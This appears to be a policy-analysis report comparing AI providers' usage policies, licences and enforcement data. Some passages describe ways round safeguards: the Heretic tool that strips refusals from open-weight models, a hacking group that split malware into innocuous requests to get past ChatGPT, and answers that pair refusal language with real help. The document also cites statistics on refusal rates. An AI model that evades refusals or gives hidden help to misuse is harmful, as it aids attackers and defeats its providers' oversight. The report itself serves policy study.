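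Providers obtain acceptance in much the same way, by treating use as agreement. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which incorporate the use policy, people agree to the terms by accessing the service. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) bind customers to its policy whenever they use Mistral's own infrastructure. Under Meta's and OpenAI's open-weight policies, using the model amounts to agreement. None of the seven policies requires a separate, recorded acknowledgement, which would be the best evidence of acceptance.

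Sanctions usually depend on the user having an account, but those for the older Gemma models do not. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), Google may end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then delete every copy of the model. The terms also specify Californian law and a Californian court. A licence can therefore contain both parts of the ninth element, though Google would still have to discover the breach and find the user. Google may also update the list of forbidden uses, which could add restrictions to models people have already downloaded.

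OpenAI handles policy changes best, although the ten elements do not cover them. It links to the previous version of its policy, lets users sign up for notices and keeps a changelog going back to February 2021. It posted its latest revision on 21 October 2026, thirty days before the new rules took effect. Mistral AI only invites users to consult its policy "frequently". According to OpenAI's changelog, the company once reviewed applications before launch, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and relied on monitoring instead. In 2026 it added approval requirements for national security and law enforcement customers and for platforms that resell direct access to its models.

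### High-risk uses and professional advice

If the recruitment firm built its tool for ranking job applicants on one of these companies' hosted models, it would find the clearest rules in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic lists "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" among its high-risk uses and allows them on two conditions. A qualified person with the authority to change the result must review it before anyone acts on it, and the firm or its customers must tell applicants that AI played a part. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and with a licence where the law requires one.

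It also specifies when human review is unnecessary. An insurer may pay a claim in full without review, because the decision wholly favours the customer, but a person must check a reduced payment. This is good drafting because the requirement applies only where a mistake could hurt somebody.

OpenAI's answer is harder to work out. It forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in employment "without human review", which suggests that the tool is acceptable if a manager checks the rankings. But OpenAI also lists things that customers may "never" do, including evaluating individuals based on their "personal traits". A tool that rates how conscientious an applicant seems does that. The firm could not tell which clause prevails and would have to ask.

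Google forbids automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm individual rights in employment and similar fields. It does not define supervision, so a manager who approves a hundred rejections in a minute might satisfy the rule. Mistral AI has no rule on automated decisions about people.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have in effect adopted the category of restricted uses that the appendix lacked. They allow sensitive uses under certain conditions, which gives customers more guidance than a list of only acceptable and unacceptable uses.

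The rules on professional advice vary just as much. Mistral AI forbids users to give professional advice "without proper qualification" and includes "any form of health-related guidance" among its examples. Read literally, the clause would stop a gym from using the model to suggest stretching exercises unless someone there held a qualification, which the policy does not specify. OpenAI's narrower rule covers tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic expressly excludes general education on sleep, stress and exercise from its high-risk rules. Meta forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", relying on existing law to determine what that includes.

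Some old faults remain. Klyman criticised Meta for leaving "heavy machinery" undefined in its Llama 2 licence, and the Llama 4 policy still uses the phrase without defining it. Mistral AI's examples of illegal activities include content related to the "management, or operation of critical infrastructure" in energy, transport and water. Running a waterworks is legal, and the policy should clearly allow an engineer there to get a summary of a pump manual.

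### Agents

The ten elements did not cover agents, and the newer policies partly fill that gap. Anthropic makes users responsible for agents "they build or deploy", including what the agents do through browsers and connected systems. If the recruitment firm's agent collected private information about an applicant without being asked, Anthropic could still hold the firm responsible. The clause does not divide responsibility between the firm, which built the agent, and the personnel manager, who deployed it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* attributed earlier changes to the growing capabilities of the company's products and changes in how they were used.

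Anthropic goes further when a model controls machines. If a robot acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The robot must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Customers can test whether a robot meets that rule before putting it into use.

OpenAI has no separate rule for agents, but its clause on high-stakes automation covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions", so an agent that files a visa application on its own would fall under it. Google's policy predates most commercial agents and does not mention them. Meta's Llama 4 policy has a clause on third-party tools, but it covers only tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes, and an agent is more likely to do damage with an ordinary email program.

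For an open-weight agent, information about the model may do more good than any of these clauses. The Muse Glimmer card reports that attacks on the model succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time in a test of agent security, and it advises developers to deploy the model only within a larger system that has its own guardrails. A company that reads this will probably add a confirmation step before its agent sends anything, whether or not a policy requires one.

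### Exceptions for researchers

Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour are still poorly protected. OpenAI's policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, but also allows customers to use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking "within these boundaries". Someone who measures how often a model gives dangerous chemical advice is both benchmarking it and testing its safety, and cannot tell from the policy which rule applies.

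Anthropic separates two kinds of testing more clearly. People may use Claude to look for weaknesses in computer systems they own or have permission to test, and if Claude's filters block this work, they can apply for adjusted access. But anyone who wants to jailbreak Claude itself needs Anthropic's authorisation first. That leaves outsiders little room to check the company's safety claims without its permission.

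Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where public benefits substantially outweigh the harm. These exceptions are broad, but researchers cannot rely on them, because Google decides when they apply and the policy describes no procedure. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers and government bodies whose plans conflict with the Llama terms to email a detailed request. Mistral AI added a security clause to its policy after November 2025. As quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*, the clause forbids "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities" and makes no exception for authorised testers, whose work involves both.

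All these exceptions depend on the provider's discretion. None amounts to a safe harbour for researchers who have not asked beforehand.

### Commercial rules with a safety reason

In its October revision, OpenAI greatly expanded its ban on using its models to train other models. Customers may not use outputs to create a model's training data, grade its answers or select its training tasks if that model is meant to compete with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's reason is that training on a model's outputs can pass on its capabilities without its safeguards.

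The concern is real, but the rule doesn't address it well. A model can be dangerous without competing with ChatGPT, and a competitor may add better safeguards than OpenAI's own. The ban covers only alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's products, so it looks more like a commercial term than a safety measure. Anthropic's version covers training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, which fits a safety purpose better but prohibits more harmless work. The first draft called for a statement of purpose, and a useful one would separate a provider's safety motives from its commercial ones.

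### The two sentences that accompany gpt-oss

OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss is two sentences long. In one, OpenAI hopes that people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". In the other, the user agrees "to comply with all applicable law". OpenAI's policy for its hosted models, whose use it can supervise, is much longer and forbids customers to run political campaigns, offer gambling for real money or train rival models. People who download gpt-oss, whose use OpenAI cannot supervise, may do all three where the law allows.

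It is unclear whether even this short policy is binding. OpenAI releases the weights under Apache 2.0, which permits any use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models as available under that licence "and our gpt-oss usage policy". On a help page, OpenAI describes the licence's broad rights as "subject to" the policy, which sounds like a condition.

The gpt-oss usage policy makes more sense as a separate promise that people give by using the model than as a condition of the licence. Apache 2.0 contains no such condition, and OpenAI did not add one. If the policy were a condition, a shop that used gpt-oss to write an advertisement and broke a minor rule on displaying prices could lose its right to use the model. A separate promise might bind someone who saw the policy file before downloading the model. It is much weaker against someone who never opened the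 file, because American courts, as Chae and colleagues describe, are sceptical of terms that users had no real notice of.

People who get the model from someone other than the provider may not have a chance to see the policy. On Hugging Face, Kenan023214 deleted the policy file from a copy of the repository (*Delete USAGE_POLICY*), so anyone who downloads that copy gets the same model without the policy. Apache 2.0 appears to allow this, because the file is neither the licence nor a notice of authorship.

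Even a binding promise would change little, because users must obey the law regardless and OpenAI would struggle to show that a stranger's fraud had cost it money. The policy is weak, but it has the advantage of restricting no lawful use, so it is unlikely to disqualify a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. It does fall slightly short of the code of practice, because the final copyright chapter requires a notice that mentions copyright infringement and the policy refers only to "all applicable law". Adding "including copyright law" would probably fix this.

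### Google and Meta turn to Apache 2.0

Two of the largest publishers of restricted open weights have since released models without a use-restricted licence. Google moved its Gemma series to Apache 2.0 with *Gemma 4* (2026), announced on 2 April. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. Google said that developers wanted autonomy, control and clarity, and that they could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", meaning Google's own terms.

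The older terms required anyone who passed on a Gemma model to write the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipient. The same requirement applied to other models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. Google could also restrict use "remotely or otherwise", a phrase that also appears in BigScience's licence for BLOOM. These terms still apply to the older models, so a company that runs both an older Gemma model and Gemma 4 has a list of forbidden uses only for the older one.

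Meta made a similar move in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* incorporates the acceptable use policy, but Muse Glimmer has a "clean Apache 2.0 license", according to *Introducing Muse Glimmer* by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). *Meta AI*, by the hosting company Baseten, mentions a usage policy for the model as well. If that policy is a separate document, as with gpt-oss, it raises the same doubts about whether it is binding.

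Both changes came after the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. They fit the prediction that the open-source exemption would discourage licence restrictions, but they are weak evidence for it. Google's announcement does not mention the AI Act, and the wish to attract developers explains the change well enough. Whatever the cause, a regulator who relied on licences to restrict use would find fewer such restrictions in the licences of the newest American models.

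Other open-weight developers restrict commercial use more than user conduct. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence with one added paragraph (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The paragraph requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. This protects Moonshot's reputation but does not address misuse.

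### Cruelty to models

Providers also add rules that no regulator has asked for. In its November policy, Anthropic forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The clause ends a list of rules that mostly protect people, such as bans on bullying and encouraging suicide.

Anthropic announced the ban in October 2026. The clause states no exceptions for fiction or research. A careful reader could infer them from "sustained" and "needless", but a novelist who spends weeks writing scenes in which a character torments a robot would want them stated.

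Nobody knows whether AI models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. It is therefore unclear whether the clause on cruelty to models serves the policy's purpose of preventing "real-world harm", since cruelty to a model that cannot suffer harms nobody directly. But if models can suffer, the clause may be one of the more important ones in the document. A ban limited to needless cruelty is a reasonable precaution because it restricts users very little.

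People who are sure that AI systems cannot suffer will still see no need for the cruelty clause. If a code prescribed every forbidden use, its drafters would have to take a side. The first draft avoided disputes like this one by leaving the prohibitions to each provider.

### The dispute with the US defence department

A large customer can also try to decide what a policy contains. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) records that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security in February 2026, after the company refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. ConductAtlas expected the designation to bring restrictions or closer scrutiny for federal contracting officers, and listed defence contractors among those affected.

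The department's side has a serious argument. Laws and elected officials already limit what armed forces may do, and a private company has no mandate to add more limits. A supplier that can cut off a hosted model during an operation is also a practical risk, even if its reasons are good. On the other side, a company that sells to the state is still free to choose what it sells. Existing law may not address uses that AI makes practical, such as reading millions of people's messages at once, and the developer may know better than the buyer how often its model makes mistakes. The point about mistakes is stronger for autonomous weapons, where an error can kill someone before anybody notices, than for surveillance, where the main concern is that the system might be too effective.

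Calling the company a supply chain risk is harder to defend than refusing its terms. The department could have bought from someone else. The label also affects other contractors, so it puts pressure on the company well beyond the contract in dispute.

Anthropic's policy still forbids using its models to develop weapons or to track people without their consent, and it lists "battlefield management" as a banned form of tracking. But Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI, which reportedly dropped its ban on military uses in 2024, now must review and approve national security work. It also applies separate principles on mass domestic surveillance and on human judgment over the use of force. Mistral AI's policy lists "military and warfare" among its prohibitions, while Google's does not mention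 weapons or armed forces.

The most powerful customers can therefore get terms that differ from the published policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose that they make exceptions for governments. That is more than Klyman could find out about custom contracts in 2024, but neither policy names the customers or gives their terms.

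## Evidence on compliance with use policies and their enforcement

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether people comply with use policies is indirect. The best test would give a model to two similar groups, one with the rules and one without, and count how often each did what the rules forbid. Instead, researchers have traced whether restrictions stay attached to open-weight models as people copy and adapt them. The main figures for hosted models are the companies' own counts of the accounts they closed.

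### Restrictions lost in redistribution

A restriction reaches later users only if everyone who passes on the model also passes on its terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected data on 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025 and selected the 9,112 with more than twenty likes. They then searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models, and analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model. They compared each model's licence with the licences of the projects that used it.

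Only 0.4 per cent of the projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence, the category that includes most use restrictions, kept a licence of that kind. Across all licences, the project broke the model's terms, by the researchers' rules, in 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 85 per cent of these conflicts, a project under a permissive licence such as MIT used a model with a machine-learning licence.

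These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. Suppose a programmer publishes a chatbot under the MIT licence, and the code fetches a Llama model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The MIT licence covers only the programmer's code, and the programmer has not passed on any weights. Jewitt and colleagues would still count a conflict, because they read machine-learning licences as requiring every application to include the original terms. The result depends heavily on that reading. The conflict rate is 3.2 per cent under the compatibility rules of the EU's licensing tool, although those rules were not designed for machine-learning licences. Even if few of these programmers broke a contract, people who look through a project's files will rarely find the model's list of forbidden uses.

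Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied modified models instead of applications. Developers on Hugging Face had recorded 320,065 cases of one model deriving from another, and the two models' licences differed in 15 per cent of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to more permissive ones. Developers who changed Google's Gemma licence, which requires people to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. The 15 per cent is an average over all licences, and most models started with a permissive one, so the rate for restrictive licences alone could be much higher.

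Advice outside the licence also gets lost when models are modified. Laufer and colleagues found that an original model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards whose wording suggests software wrote them. If Halden, the invented provider, warned in its model card that it had not tested the model on Polish CVs, a recruitment firm that downloaded somebody else's modified copy might never see the warning.

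Programmers also neglect conditions that take almost no effort to meet. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined models and applications labelled with permissive licences, which usually require people to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. They found that 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the full licence text. Among applications using a model that did have the right documents, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice. Programmers were far more careful with their own work, and 74.2 per cent of the applications had both a licence text and a copyright notice of their own. Hardly anyone objects to copyright notices on principle, so programmers probably drop use restrictions more from carelessness about model licences than from a wish to misuse the models.

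None of this research shows what people did with the models. Knowing whether a project kept or dropped an OpenRAIL licence does not tell us whether it summarises recipes or harasses people. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, support use-restricted licences and found them on 12.1 per cent of the licensed models on Hugging Face, but they describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Software can scan public code for a restricted model, but it often cannot tell what the model is being used for. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for complaints, and hidden marks that would let developers recognise their model or its output. These marks would help a developer prove which model someone used, but a person would still have to judge whether the use was forbidden.

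### Lawsuits and takedown notices

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that, by December 2024, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions. Developers had only suspended accounts. They had many potential defendants, because licences for downloadable image models such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used the models to make such images. The San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that offered these images, but under a Californian statute on business practices, not a model licence.

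Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers would lose if they sued. They do not think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because the largest developers can easily afford lawyers. They share the doubt Klyman reported about copyright in trained models, and think model outputs are probably not subject to copyright in the United States either. A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright law leaves unprotected. And if one of Halden's API customers posts the model's answers on a public forum, a rival who trains a model on them has made no agreement with Halden.

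The two lawyers conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid, though they concede that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse. Their analysis concerns American law, and European courts could treat the contracts differently. It still gives a regulator good reason not to count a licence term as a safeguard until a court has enforced one.

A takedown notice is cheaper than a lawsuit because the sender only has to persuade a website's operator. In March 2023, Meta asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading its first LLaMA model (Meta, 2023). Meta's complaint was about unauthorised copying, and it did not accuse anyone of using the model for a prohibited purpose.

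Heretic is a program that removes built-in refusals from open-weight models. Its creator counted more than 3,500 altered models with 13 million downloads, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). In May 2026, Meta sent the project a legal notice about models derived from Llama, and the project deleted them from every repository it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that Meta's exact claims are not fully public, so Meta may have relied on its use policy or on something else.

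CDT Europe had named takedowns as the practical benefit of use-restricted licences, and the Heretic case suggests that this benefit is limited. The notice worked because the project was identifiable and chose to comply, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Heretic's developers also opened a second site with a German host and started work on keeping their models available without depending on any one provider.

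### Hosting sites that forbid misuse

Hosting sites can enforce their own rules whatever a model's licence permits. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. It acted under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users saved the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. After a reporter sent Hugging Face the addresses of several such models, it removed some and left others online, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

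A year later, the research organisation AI Forensics (2026) investigated Hugging Face's Spaces, which let people run models in a web browser. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026), the researchers first asked nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. They then posted a decoy editing tool that recorded visitors' requests without producing any images.

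MLex (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the requests were sexual and that 83 per cent of those were attempts to sexualise a person. These attempts made up roughly 60 per cent of all requests, although the site's policies prohibit such content. The prohibition plainly did not deter most visitors to these tools. However, people looking for a free image editor are not typical of all AI users, and the investigation could not show how many more would have made such requests without the prohibition. Hugging Face cannot blame open weights, because Spaces are part of its own cloud service, where it can remove a tool or block a request.

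### What counts of banned accounts show

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months, first as *Platform Security* (2025) and more recently as *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The appeals figure for late 2025 also appears on the website of No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
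| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen with them. Anthropic may have gained users or become better at detecting breaches. It does not give the total number of accounts alongside these figures, so readers cannot calculate a ban rate from them. One person can also open many accounts, so the number of bans may exceed the number of people banned.

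The stated grounds for bans have also changed. In the August 2025 edition, Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its usage policy. In the January 2026 edition, it added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* confirms that opening an account from an unsupported location can lead to a ban. The number of bans can therefore include students who opened an account from such a location to get help with homework, as well as people who committed fraud.

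The figures are even less useful for estimating wrongful bans. Anthropic overturned about 4 per cent of appealed bans in late 2024, 3 per cent in late 2025 and 11 per cent in early 2026, when it restored 42,000 accounts. It may have made more mistakes in 2026 or reviewed appeals more generously. Only about 3.5 per cent of bans in early 2026 led to an appeal, and the people who appealed are not a random sample. Someone with a wrongly closed account has more reason to complain than a fraudster, but may also switch to another chatbot. If only 1 per cent of the bans that nobody appealed were wrong, that would add 110,000 mistakes.

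Misuse that nobody detects is missing from the count. Anthropic's figures on child safety show how much detection depends on the type of misuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the American centre that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Most fraudulent letters and fake reviews have no comparable list of known material, so a provider will probably miss a larger share of them.

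Reports on individual cases give a better idea of how enforcement works. In October 2025 OpenAI described several groups whose accounts it had banned, including a Russian-speaking one that was developing malicious software, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Russian, North Korean, and Chinese Hackers Misusing ChatGPT for Cyberattacks* (2025). ChatGPT refused the group's direct requests, so the group asked for pieces of code that were not inherently malicious and assembled them itself. OpenAI recognised a pattern because the group kept working on the same code across conversations.

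The case is a good argument for having a written policy on a hosted model. A filter that judges one answer at a time would have found little to block. A rule against developing malicious software covers the user's purpose, so it gave OpenAI grounds to close the accounts. But the group already had its code by then. Anthropic also acted too late to prevent all the damage in a campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Attackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate about thirty attacks and had stolen data from four victims, according to Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025). China denies involvement. Companies choose which cases to publish, so these reports cannot show how many similar groups went unnoticed.

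Other disclosures would make the counts more useful. In their 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues check whether a company publishes a representative, anonymised sample of queries sorted by type of use. Outsiders could use such a sample to estimate how common a forbidden use is and compare the result with the number of bans. The index also covers how usage divides between countries and between consumers and businesses. Such data is far more informative than the general enforcement details that ten of fourteen developers disclosed in 2024.

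EU law already requires some companies to publish enforcement data. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, Anthropic must report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers, for example, how the company and its search provider block web addresses that contain illegal material. A regulator that wanted similar figures for use policies could extend this reporting to the rest of the service.

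### Whether users know the rules

People cannot deliberately follow a policy they have never read. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues suggest that programmers choose permissive licences partly because they know little about licensing, and partly because of convenience and platforms' default settings. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the licences without asking the programmers.

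Refusals seldom teach users the rules, though they could. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted models' refusals of harmful requests by the reason given. About 70 per cent appealed to ethics, 23 per cent gave no reason and only 6 per cent mentioned a policy. These shares varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for 92 per cent of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason for 92 per cent of its own. Users who receive either kind of refusal do not learn which rule applies, whether a different purpose would be acceptable or whether their account is at risk. A provider could easily fix this by linking to the relevant clause.

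### Whether refusals match the written rules

The models in the same study complied with between 8 and 38 per cent of the requests. They refused 95 per cent of requests about violent crimes and 92 per cent of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47 per cent of requests for specialised advice. Written policies follow a similar pattern, since all thirty in Klyman's survey banned illegal content but only eight named medical advice. The policies may have shaped the refusals, or developers may have based both on the same idea of what is harmful. Many providers allow general information on health or law, so a low refusal rate for advice is not necessarily a failure.

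*BMMS* (2026) compares models' behaviour with written rules more directly, using mainly rules from developers' specifications of how their models should behave. But it left 88 rules, or 18 per cent, untested, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers' use policies prohibit. It argues that models obey these rules most reliably, so leaving them out makes the models look worse than they are. The refusal rates for violent crimes support that view. Still, these are the rules that matter most if a model breaks them, and use policies without an exception for research make compliance with them harder to check. The grading may also be biased, because a Claude model judged the main results and Anthropic had written one of the specifications.

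Another approach, used in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), is to ask a model for its own rules and then test whether it follows them. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule, for instance, was to refuse all requests for sexual violence, however the user frames them. This approach measures whether a model's behavior matches its stated rules, but not whether it follows its provider's policy, because the model may describe that policy wrongly.

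One case in the audit also shows that a refusal may not come from the model. When the researchers sent a question about hunting a person to OpenAI's o4-mini through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Azure's filter blocked it before the model could answer. The researchers counted this as a refusal, but the filter applied Azure's content policy, not OpenAI's usage policy. The same model accessed through another company could give a different result.

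Refusal rates can also be misleading because a model may decline a request in words but help anyway, and a simple count would record that answer as a refusal. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), an exploratory case study, found answers that combined refusal language with substantial practical help. Requests that presented surveillance as an ordinary task in data analysis or infrastructure design might also escape filters trained on openly harmful language. The study covers one product and one type of misuse, so it does not establish how common the problem is. To check whether a model follows a policy, auditors should still have people read a sample of its answers.

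### Removing an ability instead of forbidding its use

Tools like Heretic make it almost as easy to remove refusals from an open-weight model as to delete its licence file. Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

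This evidence is clearer than any of the figures on use policies, because Moonshot compared similar models with and without the measure. But the effect was limited. The model with the measure failed about twice as often as the one without it, but still scored above 80 per cent. It also outperformed its predecessor, because progress in general ability more than made up for what Moonshot had removed.

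The removal still had some value because Moonshot's other safeguards had been weak. British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), and its safeguards did not block attempts to develop attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For its new model, Moonshot changed the training instead of relying only on filters (The News International, *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*). To undo that change, a user would have to teach the model the missing skills, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise.

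When a developer removes an ability from a model, everyone loses it, including a hospital security team that wants to find weaknesses in its own software. Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organisations secure old systems. A use policy can permit the hospital's work and forbid a criminal's, but when both can download the model's weights, only the hospital is likely to obey it. A provider that hosts its model can check who is asking and give the hospital wider access.

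For many kinds of misuse, developers cannot remove a model's harmful ability without also removing a legitimate one. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a fraudulent email that looks identical to a harmless one and differs only in the sender's purpose. Any model that can write a polite reminder from a bank can also write the fraudulent version.
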